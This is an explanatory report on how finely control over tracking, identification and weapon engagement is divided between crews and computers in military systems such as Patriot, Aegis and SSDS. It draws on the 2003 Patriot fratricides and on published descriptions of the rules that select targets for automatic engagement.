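# How Finely to Divide Control Between People and Machines in Military Command and Engagement Systems

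## What is being divided between person and machine, and in what units?

Warships and air-defence batteries use computer systems that help a crew track everything moving nearby and, if necessary, shoot at it. On a ship, this is the combat management system, which takes in data from radar and other sensors, shows the surroundings on the operators' screens and passes orders to the weapons. Either a person or the machine could do much of the work between receiving the data and sending the orders, and many of these systems give the crew some choice about which does it.

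*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer from the US Army Research Laboratory, describes how anti-aircraft guns once put up a curtain of fire against anything that threatened, with little coordination between units. Missiles were too expensive to use that way, so from the mid-1950s somebody had to pick the right unit to fire one or two at each attacker. Computers gradually took over part of this job. The Army's Missile Minder system recommended which unit should take which target, and its operators could also let it issue the orders. Patriot, a ground-based missile system that the Army fielded in the early 1980s, has some of this decision logic in the weapon system itself.

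In nearly all military command and engagement systems, the machine does some of the work and people do the rest. Hawley and colleagues, following the engineer Thomas Sheridan, call fully manual and fully automatic systems the exception, though people outside the field tend to picture only those two kinds. A useful description therefore has to cover both how much the machine does unaided and which tasks those are.

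### One track through six tasks

Most of the work concerns tracks, which are the system's records of detected objects. Each track holds one object's position and motion, plus whatever the crew and the machine have worked out about it. In *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, de Greef and Arciszewski describe six main tasks that a naval command crew carries out in relation to a track.

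Suppose a frigate's radar picks up something sixty miles away. Correlation first joins the separate sensor readings into a single track. The new track has the identity "pending", meaning only that no operator has had time to look at it. Classification settles what kind of object it is, in this case an aeroplane, and identification settles whether it is friendly, neutral or hostile. Often the operator cannot be that definite, so there are labels for weaker conclusions. An "assumed friendly" track seems friendly and a "suspect" track seems hostile, but the hard data are missing. An "unknown" track could be anything.

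Much of the evidence is behaviour. Arciszewski and de Greef give typical cues in *A Smarter Common Operational Picture*. An aircraft that keeps to a civilian airway, transmits a friendly identification code and matches its flight plan is probably an airliner. One that comes in low on a path passing close to the ship, with a fire-control radar (which aims weapons) switched on, looks like an attacker.

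In behaviour monitoring, the crew must keep watching tracks it has already labelled, because an aeroplane can leave its airway. Threat assessment means judging how much danger a track poses to the ship or to other friendly units. It is separate from identification because a hostile aircraft may not attack. Engagement covers both deciding to use force and carrying out that decision.

The crew works on many tracks at once and may have to return to identification when a track suddenly turns towards the ship, so the work doesn't follow a single sequence. De Greef and Arciszewski report that dividing the work by task alone has proved difficult. They point out that each track has to be identified separately. A crew could therefore hand the machine all identification, or only the identification of certain tracks.

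### Four modes, and what happens if the operator does nothing

Each of these pieces of work can be done in four main modes. They are easiest to tell apart by imagining what happens if the operator never touches the console.

- In manual mode a person decides and starts the action, and the machine at most displays information. If the operator does nothing, nothing happens.
- In semi-automatic mode the machine proposes or prepares an action and carries it out only if a person consents. If the operator does nothing, the proposal just sits there.
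- In supervised automatic mode the machine acts unless a person stops it. If the operator does nothing, the action goes ahead. Patriot's own name for this mode is simply "automatic".
- In automatic mode the machine acts and nobody has the job of stepping in. What the operator does makes no difference.

"Action" here covers more than firing, and in identification it means labeling a track. In manual mode, a track that everyone ignores stays pending, whereas in supervised automatic mode the machine labels it neutral or hostile, and that label stays until someone objects.

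The major step is from semi-automatic to supervised automatic mode, because the system stops waiting for the crew's approval and instead fires unless the crew intervenes. An overloaded crew in semi-automatic mode may fail to shoot at something it should have, while in supervised automatic mode it is likely to fail by not stopping a shot in time.

A more familiar vocabulary places the human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, but these labels are less precise than they sound. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, applies them to an eight-level scale developed by NASA. At the fourth level the machine proposes tasks and the human selects one, so the study counts the human as in the loop. But if the human selects nothing within a preset time, the machine goes ahead with its own proposal. When the study applies this level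 to a fleet of uncrewed boats, it uses the label "human-approved execution", although the boats act either when a human approves or when a visible countdown runs out. If the countdown runs out, no human has approved the action, so by the test of the idle operator this is supervised automatic mode.

### Levels and stages

Ranking automation on a numbered scale goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people control underwater vehicles remotely. Hawley and colleagues reprint a ten-level version that Sheridan published in 1992. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a set of actions, at level 3 it narrows the set, and at level 4 it suggests one action. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 it gives the operator a limited time to veto. From level 7 up it acts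 first. Levels 7 to 9 differ mainly in whether it then tells the operator, and at level 10 it ignores the operator.

The four modes fit this scale fairly easily. Level 1 is manual, level 5 semi-automatic, level 6 supervised automatic and level 10 automatic. Levels 2 to 4 fall between manual and semi-automatic, because the computer makes proposals but takes no action if the person doesn't respond. Levels 7 to 9 are mostly automatic, although a person told afterwards may still have time to reverse a slow action, such as turning a boat. That is much less likely with a missile launch.

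A single number for the level of automation doesn't specify which task is automated, and a machine that sorts radar data at level 10 is very different from one that fires at level 10. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four stages: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. Each stage has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic.

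The six naval tasks map only roughly onto these stages. Correlation belongs with the early handling of information. Classification, identification, monitoring and threat assessment are mostly analysis, and engagement spans the last two stages. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe THAAD, an American system for intercepting ballistic missiles, as having relatively high automation in the first three stages, including the selection of a decision, and low automation in the last, so that a human keeps control over execution. Functions can be divided coarsely or finely, and describing this arrangement requires dividing engagement into selecting a decision and executing it.

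### The allocation table

Granularity is the size of the unit that gets a single mode. The unit can be as large as the whole system or as small as one track. In the tables below, each row is a task, each column is a track class (a group of tracks that the crew wants treated alike), and each cell holds a mode. The tables use three of the six tasks and three track classes, and their modes are invented for illustration.

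The coarsest setting is one mode everywhere:

| Function | Ballistic missiles | Identified aircraft | Unidentified tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour monitoring | Semi-automatic | Semi-automatic | Semi-automatic |
| Threat assessment | Semi-automatic | Semi-automatic | Semi-automatic |
| Engagement | Semi-automatic | Semi-automatic | Semi-automatic |

A coarse division of control, such as Patriot's switch between semi-automatic and automatic mode, gives the operator one setting to make and remember.

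The crew can instead choose one mode per row:

| Function | Ballistic missiles | Identified aircraft | Unidentified tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour monitoring | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Threat assessment | Supervised automatic | Supervised automatic | Supervised automatic |
| Engagement | Semi-automatic | Semi-automatic | Semi-automatic |

This follows the four stages, with more automation in the early ones and less in the decision to fire. It becomes a problem when ballistic missiles arrive too fast for the crew to approve each shot. To let the machine fire at them without waiting, the crew would have to change the whole engagement row, and the machine would then also fire at aircraft unless someone stopped it.

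Or the crew can choose one mode per column:

| Function | Ballistic missiles | Identified aircraft | Unidentified tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour monitoring | Supervised automatic | Semi-automatic | Manual |
| Threat assessment | Supervised automatic | Semi-automatic | Manual |
| Engagement | Supervised automatic | Semi-automatic | Manual |

The missiles now have their own setting. But the last column shows that by making sure the machine never shoots at unidentified tracks, the crew has also given up the machine's help in watching them, even though these tracks need watching most.

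Separate cells remove both problems:

| Function | Ballistic missiles | Identified aircraft | Unidentified tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour monitoring | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Threat assessment | Supervised automatic | Supervised automatic | Semi-automatic |
| Engagement | Supervised automatic | Semi-automatic | Manual |

The drawback of finer division is the number of settings. With *f* functions and *c* track classes, the four arrangements need 1, *f*, *c* and *f* × *c* settings. For all six tasks and three classes, that is 1, 6, 3 and 18. If each of the 18 settings can take any of four modes, there are 4¹⁸ possible combinations, or nearly 69 billion, and the crew has to know which one is in force.

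Assigning control track by track makes the table far larger. In the busiest scenario of one experiment by de Greef and Arciszewski, 34 tracks lay within 38 nautical miles of the ship. Six tasks on 34 tracks would mean 204 cells, too many for a crew to set by hand while under attack. Track classes and rule sets are two ways to fill many cells at once. A rule set is a group of doctrine statements that the crew switches on or off together. Each statement is a written rule that pairs conditions on a track with an action.

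There is a catch in the columns. A track gets its column from classification and identification, which are themselves rows of the full table. If the machine or the operator mistakes a friendly aircraft for a ballistic missile, the aircraft lands in the missile column, and in the last table that means the machine will fire unless someone intervenes. The danger is real enough: Hawley and colleagues trace Patriot's attacks on friendly forces in the two Gulf wars to misclassified tracks. With one mode everywhere, such an error can still lead to a bad recommendation, but it does not also change how much the machine may do unaided. So the finer the columns, the more depends on getting the early tasks right. (Correlation cannot vary by column at all, at least for a new track, because the track has no class yet.)

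### When and where a setting applies

The mode in a cell can change with the track's position, which at sea often amounts to how much time is left. De Greef and Arciszewski give several ranges that could trigger a change. One is the identification safety range, a critical distance by which the crew should have identified a track. Another is a weapon's minimum range, inside which it cannot be used. Within one cell, a crew might therefore set identification to semi-automatic for distant tracks and to supervised automatic for any track that crosses the identification safety range without a label.

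In their scheme, this kind of trigger is a safety net for one track that the crew has missed, perhaps because it was attending to something else. Such triggers should be exceptional, and they can occur even when the crew as a whole is not overloaded.

The division can also change over time. Van Tuijn and colleagues propose that a crew configure the modes for its uncrewed boats before a mission. Some critical tasks would then stay locked to human approval until the mission ends, while other tasks could switch modes during it. In Sheridan's distinction, as Hawley and colleagues explain it, people and machines share control when they handle different parts of the work at the same time, as in a table with mixed cells. They trade control when a piece of work passes from one to the other, as happens when the mode in a cell changes.

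### Granularity and level are different things

Level is how far a given cell lies towards full automation, and granularity is how many cells the crew can set independently. A fine division is therefore not necessarily cautious, nor a coarse one necessarily automated. For example, a ship with every function in manual mode has a setting just as coarse as one with every function in automatic mode.

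Contrary to intuition, the finest division of control in the tables above gives the machine more authority over weapons than the coarsest. In the first table, the coarsest, the machine never fires without consent, while in the last, the finest, it fires at ballistic missiles unless someone stops it.

Granularity also depends on what the crew could set, rather than on what it has set today. If a crew with eighteen separate controls leaves them all on manual in a quiet port, its table looks the same as that of a ship with a single switch set to manual. However, only the crew with eighteen controls can change one cell without changing the other seventeen.

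Van Tuijn and colleagues separately varied the level of automation and how finely control was divided, on a very small scale. They first drew up two designs for the uncrewed boats, each with one level of automation throughout. In one, the human selects tasks that the machine proposes. In the other, the human sets goals and the machine acts on them. The two designs differ in level but divide control equally coarsely. Two naval experts tried both in a scenario of rising urgency and showed no clear preference for either. The researchers then built a mixed design, with more automation in observing and interpreting than in deciding, and with the action stage split between routine manoeuvres and safety-critical ones. Two further experts assessed it, and they too preferred different levels at different steps. Feedback from four people on a concept interface is too little evidence to settle whether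 a finer division is better, and the researchers note that operators using the mixed design may lose track of who is in control.

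## What happens when one mode covers the whole system?

Patriot is the closest real example of a table with the same mode in every cell. A Patriot battery has a radar, up to eight launchers and a truck-mounted cabin where two operators fight the air battle from consoles. A battalion headquarters with a similar cabin coordinates up to six batteries. The Department of the Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual from the system's early years, describes two engagement modes, semi-automatic and automatic.

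In both semi-automatic and automatic mode, the computer tracks what the radar finds, works out which tracks threaten the places the battery is defending, and queues them. Threats to the most important place come first, and a target moves up when fewer than ten seconds remain for a launch that could still stop it. In semi-automatic mode the queue is only advice, and an operator has to select each target and press the engage switch. In automatic mode the computer works through the queue and fires. The operators mostly watch, though they can override the computer or fire at targets of their own choosing. This is supervised automatic mode by the test of the idle operator.

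A separate switch sets identification to automatic or manual. In automatic mode, the computer keeps a score for each track. A track gains points for friendly signs, such as staying inside a safe-passage corridor, and loses them for hostile ones, such as entering a prohibited zone or jamming the radar. The computer uses the total to label the track friend, assumed friend, unknown or hostile. It has three sets of weights, for peacetime, heightened alert and war. In manual mode, every track starts as unknown and an operator has to label it, unless the aircraft gives a valid reply to the encrypted "identification friend or foe" (IFF) challenge, a radio question that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The computer marks an aircraft that gives a valid reply as a true friend in either mode.

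Even in 1987, the crew had two switches, which gave four combinations. It could let the computer identify everything and still approve every shot itself. The manual recommends automatic identification as faster and more consistent.

There were also limits on where automatic mode could fire. Commanders gave each zone of airspace one of three weapons control statuses, called hold, tight and free. The table shows when the computer could fire by itself in automatic mode:

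| Track's identity | Weapons hold | Weapons tight | Weapons free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind of friend | No | No | No |
| Unknown | No | No | Yes |
| Hostile | No | Yes | Yes |

An operator could still engage a hostile track by hand in a hold zone. If nobody chose a status, the battery's area defaulted to tight.

These rules divide control much more finely than "one switch" suggests, but they sort tracks by identity and place, not by what kind of object a hostile track is. Once a track was labeled "hostile" in a tight or free zone, a single engagement mode governed it, so its treatment depended on that label.

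### Logic borrowed from Safeguard

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist and lead author of the Army's 2005 primer, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that in semi-automatic mode Patriot was a modest advance on its predecessor, the Hawk missile system, but that automatic mode was a leap. One of the prime contractor's engineers told him that the automatic mode's engagement logic had been adapted from Safeguard.

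Safeguard, deployed briefly in the 1970s, was the first operational American system for shooting down ballistic missiles. Once a human gave the go-ahead, the computer fought the battle more or less alone. Hawley thinks that was reasonable for its job, which was to meet the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Breaking Defense, an online defence magazine, explains that almost anything Safeguard detected there would be hostile and a single miss could kill millions, whereas Patriot works lower down, where the sky is full of friendly aircraft and a track is much easier to misidentify.

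Hawley's main complaint is that Patriot's automatic mode was mostly "all-or-none". It had few "decision leverage points", meaning places in the engagement process where an operator could influence the computer's logic while leaving the rest of the work to it. The zones and weapons control statuses don't really solve this, because they let a commander set rules for part of the sky in advance but give an operator little influence over a doubtful track already in the engagement process.

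Hawley also calls the engagement logic "brittle", meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. A brittle program may excel at the cases its designers had in mind but go wrong when a case falls between its categories, because it still has to put the case in one of them. He thinks human operators should handle such cases, provided they have the time and the expertise.

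The Army at first shared some of this caution. When it fielded Patriot, it advised crews against using automatic mode, which stayed in the system partly because it was available and partly for possible Cold War emergencies. From 1988, upgrades gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scuds. According to Hawley, the apparent success made the Army complacent, and it came to rely on automatic mode while cutting crew experience and training.

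That success was doubtful. According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), President George H. W. Bush claimed that Patriot had brought down 41 of 42 Scuds, but a congressional investigation put the number at no more than four of 47.

Testing had also given warnings. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, reports that the computer misclassified tracks in a series of operational tests. People assumed operators would make up for these errors, and nobody tested whether they could.

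Hawley is not a neutral witness, since he had argued against automatic mode for years, and the link to Safeguard rests on one engineer's remark to him. But the mismatch he describes does not depend on that remark, and the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, also judged Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software a poor match for the 2003 war in Iraq. The Army had trained operators to trust the software and run the system largely automatically, which would suit a heavy missile attack. Instead, there were nine engagements of ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

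### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the official inquiry, describes the second aircraft's accident.

The Tornado had just begun its descent. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, heading straight for the battery. The crew's equipment sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. The track now met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. The Patriot missile hit the aircraft at about 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard.

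This happened only because several separate faults coincided. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado fitted them. The inquiry board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq actually had. The Tornado's IFF had also failed, most likely through a loss of power that gave the crew no warning. Because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, the battery could reach its battalion only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. It lacked the wider air picture that might have shown a friendly aircraft coming home.

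The battery's engagement mode is less certain than most retellings suggest. The Ministry of Defence reports that the crew "launched the missile" and had about a minute to decide whether to engage, but it doesn't name a mode, and the mode is not among the eight contributory factors the board listed. Breaking Defense reports that the Patriot batteries were in automatic mode and would fire unless a human overrode them. Hawley's *Controlling armed robots* (2011), a letter in Armed Forces Journal, also treats the 2003 shoot-downs as cases of automatic mode. Bertuccelli's *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (2004), a set of slides for an MIT course, lists the shoot-downs only as "believed" to have happened in that mode.

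The word "autonomous" adds to the confusion. The inquiry lists autonomous operation as a contributory factor, and FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the system was in "autonomous mode". The inquiry uses the term to mean that the battery was working without a proper link to its battalion, regardless of whether a person or the machine fired.

These accounts may be compatible. In the 1987 manual, an operator can fire by hand while the system is in automatic mode, and a crew "deciding whether to engage" might have been deciding whether to stop the computer. But that is a guess. If the computer fired because nobody stopped it, the loss of the Tornado is evidence against automatic mode. If an operator pressed the switch, a person consented to the shot, and semi-automatic mode would probably not have prevented the loss. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.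 The board believed that even a delay would probably have saved the aircraft, since the computer would have reclassified the track as its flight path changed.

Hawley and the inquiry also disagree about the time available for the engagement decision, which Hawley puts at less than ten seconds and the inquiry at one minute. The two figures may measure different intervals, but the difference matters because ten seconds is barely enough to read the screen, while a minute leaves time to ask a question over the radio.

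### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before the system fired. They could have put the batteries in semi-automatic mode, but that would have meant giving up the speed they wanted against ballistic missiles. According to Hawley, they left the engagement mode on automatic and had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could still detect, classify and queue a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

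An operator who readied a launcher let the computer fire at any track it had already selected for engagement, without approving the track itself, as was needed. Readying the launcher looks like human consent, and for a while it worked that way.

On 2 April 2003 the system showed a false track of an incoming ballistic missile, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director, who was running the air battle at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant that the batteries should prepare to fire, but they were in automatic mode for tactical ballistic missiles, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The tactical director either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure, a common confusion with automated equipment. The interceptors destroyed a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan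 White.

The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the setting applied to one class of track and was finer than a single switch for the whole system. It was much like the last table in the previous section, where the machine could fire at missiles unless stopped but had to leave other tracks to people. The setting worked as intended for a ballistic-missile track, but the track was false.

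The sources also differ on how the F-18 became a target. In his 2007 review, Hawley writes that the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Ten years later, he writes that the computer fired at a false track using a PAC-3, a new type of interceptor that destroys its target by colliding with it. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the expected meeting point and detected the F-18 instead of the nonexistent missile. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and long-standing critic of Patriot, suggests in MIT Technology Review that batteries placed close together picked up one another's radar signals, and that their computers then linked the resulting false targets to real aircraft nearby. He also thinks something was wrong with the interceptors' homing, because they made large course corrections to reach the jets.

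Which account is right affects how finely control should be divided. If the computer mislabeled the F-18, a better classifier or a check on doubtful labels might have saved it. If Hawley's later version is right, the computer never mislabeled the F-18, and the interceptor would still have launched at a phantom target and hit the jet even if the crew had set all aircraft to manual.

An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director, saying there was enough evidence after launch to abort the missile. Hawley calls this hindsight. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and he doubts they knew for certain they had hit an F-18.

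The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, responded with about the coarsest control possible. It withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Each shot then needed specific approval from outside the unit, and a ballistic missile often leaves too little time for that. This in effect took Patriot out of the war, and it was luck that Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

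### Two out of eleven

The usual figure for these events is that two of Patriot's eleven engagements, or 18%, were attacks on friendly aircraft. The sources agree on the two numbers but not on what was counted. Hawley's 2007 review lists eleven engagements by US units, made up of nine successful ones against ballistic missiles and the two fratricides. In *Patriot Wars* he calls all eleven "ballistic missile engagements", which cannot be quite right, since the Tornado's track was labelled as an anti-radiation missile. Breaking Defense counts eleven "launches", but MIT Technology Review reports that two interceptors hit the F-18, so there must have been more launches than engagements.

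The 2007 version is the most careful and fits best with the Defense Science Board's report. The board counts nine ballistic-missile engagements, of which it judges eight successes and the ninth a probable success, and separately lists the two firings at aircraft. (It mentions three fratricide incidents, but in the third an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery.)

The percentage also depends on the denominator. Two of Patriot's eleven engagements were against its own side, but measured against the 41,000 sorties, that is about one aircraft lost for every 20,000 flights. The Defense Science Board estimates that Patriot units may have had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. When there are so few real targets, a classifier can be right almost every time and fratricides can still make up a large share of its engagements. Eleven engagements is also a very small sample, and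 one more fratricide would have raised the rate to a quarter.

### The argument for automatic mode

The same record contains the best evidence in favour of automatic mode. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board considered the missile defence a substantial success. The missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight, so they were not the hardest targets. However, the board noted that their short range and the wish to intercept them at high altitude made the task more difficult.

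Even Hawley accepts that ballistic missiles need more automation than semi-automatic mode provides. Bertuccelli's slides put the time needed to prepare a shot at roughly 50 to 100 seconds: about 20 to detect the launch, 10 to 60 to verify and identify the target, and another 20 to choose a launcher and load the data. The Al Samoud, one of the Iraqi missiles, was in the air for only three to four minutes. A crew might manage to approve a shot at one such missile, but approvals would pile up if a dozen arrived together. Hawley warns that operators who trust the machine too little could be overwhelmed in such a saturation attack.

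Then there is the cost of each kind of mistake. Bertuccelli puts a missed missile at possibly thousands of deaths and a mistaken shot at fewer than ten. Take 1,000 and 10 as round numbers, and let *p* be the probability that a track is a real missile. Firing costs fewer lives on average if

1,000*p* > 10(1 − *p*),

which is true whenever *p* is above about 1%. On that reasoning a crew should fire at a track that is almost certainly false.

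The sum is too simple. Most conventional missiles would kill far fewer than a thousand people, and firing at every track with a 1% chance of being a missile would mean about 99 shots at nothing, or at friendly aircraft, for each real missile. Pilots could hardly fly under such a system, and the Air Force's reaction in April 2003 suggests that commanders wouldn't tolerate it for long. The sum also covers only when to fire, not whether a person or a computer should do it. It supports automatic firing only where people are too slow, and the case for that is much stronger with ballistic missiles than with aircraft.

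In 2003 Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, only the right to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. The Defense Science Board expected later wars to involve missile defence and air defence at the same time. Any single mode for the whole system would then be wrong for one of the two jobs.

### What the Army changed

The most direct fix was to replace the standby trick with a new feature called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (2011), an Armed Forces Journal article. Like standby, Weapon Safe prevented automatic engagements, but it required operators to consent explicitly to engaging a track. In this report's terms, the computer still prepares engagements automatically, but the final step becomes semi-automatic. When the feature is on, an order to ready the launchers should no longer also give permission to fire.

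The Army also no longer thought two people in a van could run engagements safely, so it tried out a Fire Coordination Center in the battalion command post, modelled on the combat information centre of a Navy cruiser. If the trial worked, the centre would take over the decision to fire. Trainers added incidents like those of 2003 to the training and taught operators to question the computer's classification.

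Progress was mixed. When the Army tested new Patriot software together with the coordination centre in 2006, Hawley's team found that fratricides and the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections, were still far too frequent. The team also warned that the test unit's inadequate training undermined the validity of the results, so it is hard to tell how good the new arrangement was. In 2011 Hawley described the Army as slowly backing away from fully automatic operation. By 2017 the Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot's shots, training time had not grown much, and similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

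Hawley's 2007 review also mentions plans for a follow-on command system, which became the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS). He lists it with the Fire Coordination Center among the new concepts for giving soldiers effective control over the automation. This describes the intention at the planning stage and doesn't show how finely the fielded system lets a crew divide the work.

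## How do written rules decide which tracks are engaged automatically?

Patriot's designers fixed most of the logic its computer used to pick targets, and the crew mainly chose whether the computer could fire. On many US warships, the crew can enter part of the targeting logic themselves as doctrine statements. A doctrine statement is a rule, with conditions and an action, that a computer can apply, although "doctrine" normally means a military's agreed way of fighting.

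Aegis and the Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS) both use written rules to select which tracks are engaged automatically. Aegis is the combat system of the Navy's cruisers and destroyers, which defend whole groups of ships. SSDS defends the ship that carries it. The Navy developed SSDS for ships without Aegis, starting with a class of amphibious ships that land Marines (Norcutt, 2001, *Ship Self-Defense System Architecture*). A larger version, SSDS Mk 2, followed for aircraft carriers.

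ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report, lists Aegis and Patriot among the systems that can select and engage targets under defined conditions. Aegis has manual, semi-automatic and automatic settings, and the Navy calls the most automated one Auto-Special. In this setting, Aegis fires at a track that meets the conditions unless somebody stops it. Judged by what happens when the operator does nothing, this is a supervised automatic mode.

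The Navy does not publish the doctrine that its ships load. The most detailed public descriptions cover SSDS and an earlier self-defence system. Engineers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which helped design both systems, published these descriptions between 1991 and 2001, so today's software may well differ.

### Turning orders into numbers

The Navy's interest in quick, automatic defence grew out of missile attacks on ships. *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (Whitely, 2001) cites three: the sinking of the Israeli destroyer Elath in 1967, the loss of the British ship Sheffield in the Falklands in 1982, and the near loss of the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf in 1987. The United States was not at war when Stark was hit, so Whitely concludes that a ship may need to respond instantly even in peacetime. This is difficult because a ship in peacetime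 may be surrounded by airliners that it must not fire on.

*Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001) describes a NATO study, run from 1987 to 1991, that envisaged an agile short-range missile working under "automated rules of engagement defined by doctrine". Ordinary rules of engagement are orders that tell people when they may use force, and they rely on ideas such as hostile intent, which no radar can measure. To automate them, somebody has to replace hostile intent with things a radar can measure, such as distance, speed and direction, and accept that these won't fit every case.

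### What a rule can test

Roe, in *An Operational Computer Program to Control Self Defense Surface Missile System Operations*, describes the software for the earlier system, which the Navy was about to deliver in 1991. The computer considered every missile track, and every incoming air track that was hostile or unknown. For each one it checked:

- its identity
- its category, meaning what kind of object it was
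- how close it would pass to the ship
- its position, and how fast that was changing
- any signals it was giving off, such as radar

The computer ranked qualifying tracks by how much time was left to engage them. It calculated this time from range, closing speed and heading, and allowed for the chance of the object turning.

Engagement doctrine then determined which weapon to use, how many missiles to fire and whether the order was automatic or semi-automatic. These choices depended on how many missiles the ship had left, how busy each weapon was and whether two weapons would interfere with each other. The rules could therefore set the mode for each track, so the whole ship did not have to be in a single mode.

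SSDS can similarly recommend that the operator engage or, in automatic mode, fire weapons, start jamming and launch decoys by itself.

A rule in SSDS Mk 2 can also test whether a track is likely to be real. Radar picks up stray reflections, from land for instance, and tracking software sometimes joins them into a track with nothing behind it. Thomas, Bailey and colleagues (2001), in *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration*, explain that each track has a quality score, and that the engagement doctrine specifies the score a track must exceed before the system may engage it automatically. The score starts from the rate at which false tracks would be likely to appear in those conditions:

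quality = log₁₀(1 / expected false tracks per hour)

A score of 2 therefore means one false track in 100 hours, and a score of 5 means one in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years.

The score then rises with each new radar contact that fits the track, and falls when the radar misses it. How much it rises depends on the chance that the new contact is only a stray reflection that happened to land in the right place. For a search window of size *A* in a region of size *G* with *N* contacts per sweep, that chance is

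P = 1 − (1 − A/G)ᴺ

Suppose the window covers a thousandth of the region. With 10 contacts per sweep, the chance of a coincidence is about 1%. With 200 contacts, as might happen near a cluttered coast, it is about 18%, so each contact adds less to the score and the track takes longer to qualify.

SSDS Mk 2 normally requires a higher quality score to fire automatically than to recommend an engagement to the operator. But Thomas and colleagues also describe a quick-reaction setting, available in some conditions, in which the score needed for a recommendation is enough for automatic fire.

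The score would help with cases like the false missile track of April 2003, but it measures only whether something is there, so a friendly jet flying straight and level in clear weather would also score very well.

### One rule and three tracks

Here is an invented rule, with invented numbers, built from the kinds of condition that Roe lists:

*If an air track is hostile or unknown, is within 10 nautical miles, is closing faster than 450 knots and will pass within 1 nautical mile of the ship, engage it automatically with two short-range missiles.*

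Three tracks approach the ship. The first is a missile aimed at it. The second is a friendly jet whose identification equipment has failed, so it doesn't answer the ship's challenges. The third is a missile aimed at another ship nearby.

| Condition | Missile aimed at the ship | Friendly jet, no reply | Missile aimed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile or unknown | Hostile: yes | Unknown: yes | Hostile: yes |
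| Within 10 nautical miles | 8: yes | 9: yes | 7: yes |
| Closing faster than 450 knots | 560: yes | 480: yes | 540: yes |
| Will pass within 1 nautical mile | 0.2: yes | 0.6: yes | 3: no |
| Result | Fires | Fires | No action |

The rule works as its author intended on the first track. At 560 knots, the missile would take about 51 seconds to cover 8 nautical miles, and the ship fires without waiting for anyone.

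With the second track, the computer applies the rule correctly and attacks a friendly aircraft. Changing "hostile or unknown" to "hostile" would spare the jet, but then the ship would also not automatically engage a real missile that nobody had yet identified. Lowering the range to 5 nautical miles would give the crew more time to identify the jet but leave the weapons less time to stop a missile.

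The third track shows that a hostile object isn't necessarily a target. It could become one at any moment if the missile turns towards the ship and its predicted passing distance falls below 1 nautical mile. Thomas and colleagues note that a simple tracking filter, which assumes constant speed and direction, can show a weaving missile heading away when it has already turned back. The rule would then fail for a while to match an incoming missile. They designed a more elaborate filter partly to deal with this problem.

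A track can come to meet a rule without any operator action. In SSDS, as Norcutt describes it, each part of the software broadcasts its results to the rest whenever they change, and a change can set off other processes. If an operator or an identification program relabels a track from assumed friendly to hostile, that change may satisfy the last condition for firing. When an automatic rule is active, relabeling a track can therefore amount to an order to fire, even if the operator thinks of it as record-keeping.

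SSDS Mk 2 has separate doctrines for identification and engagement, so one set of rules can label a track and another can act on that label. Someone who checks only the engagement rules will take "hostile" as a fact about the track, when it may be the output of an identification rule.

### Who writes the rules

The designers decide first, because they choose which conditions a rule can contain. Roe wrote in 1991 that the rules for selecting weapons were mostly embedded in the program, where a crew couldn't easily change them, and he wanted operators to have more influence over doctrine. He also mentioned a plan to study whether artificial intelligence could make key changes to the doctrine as conditions changed, which would have let the machine write some of the rules.

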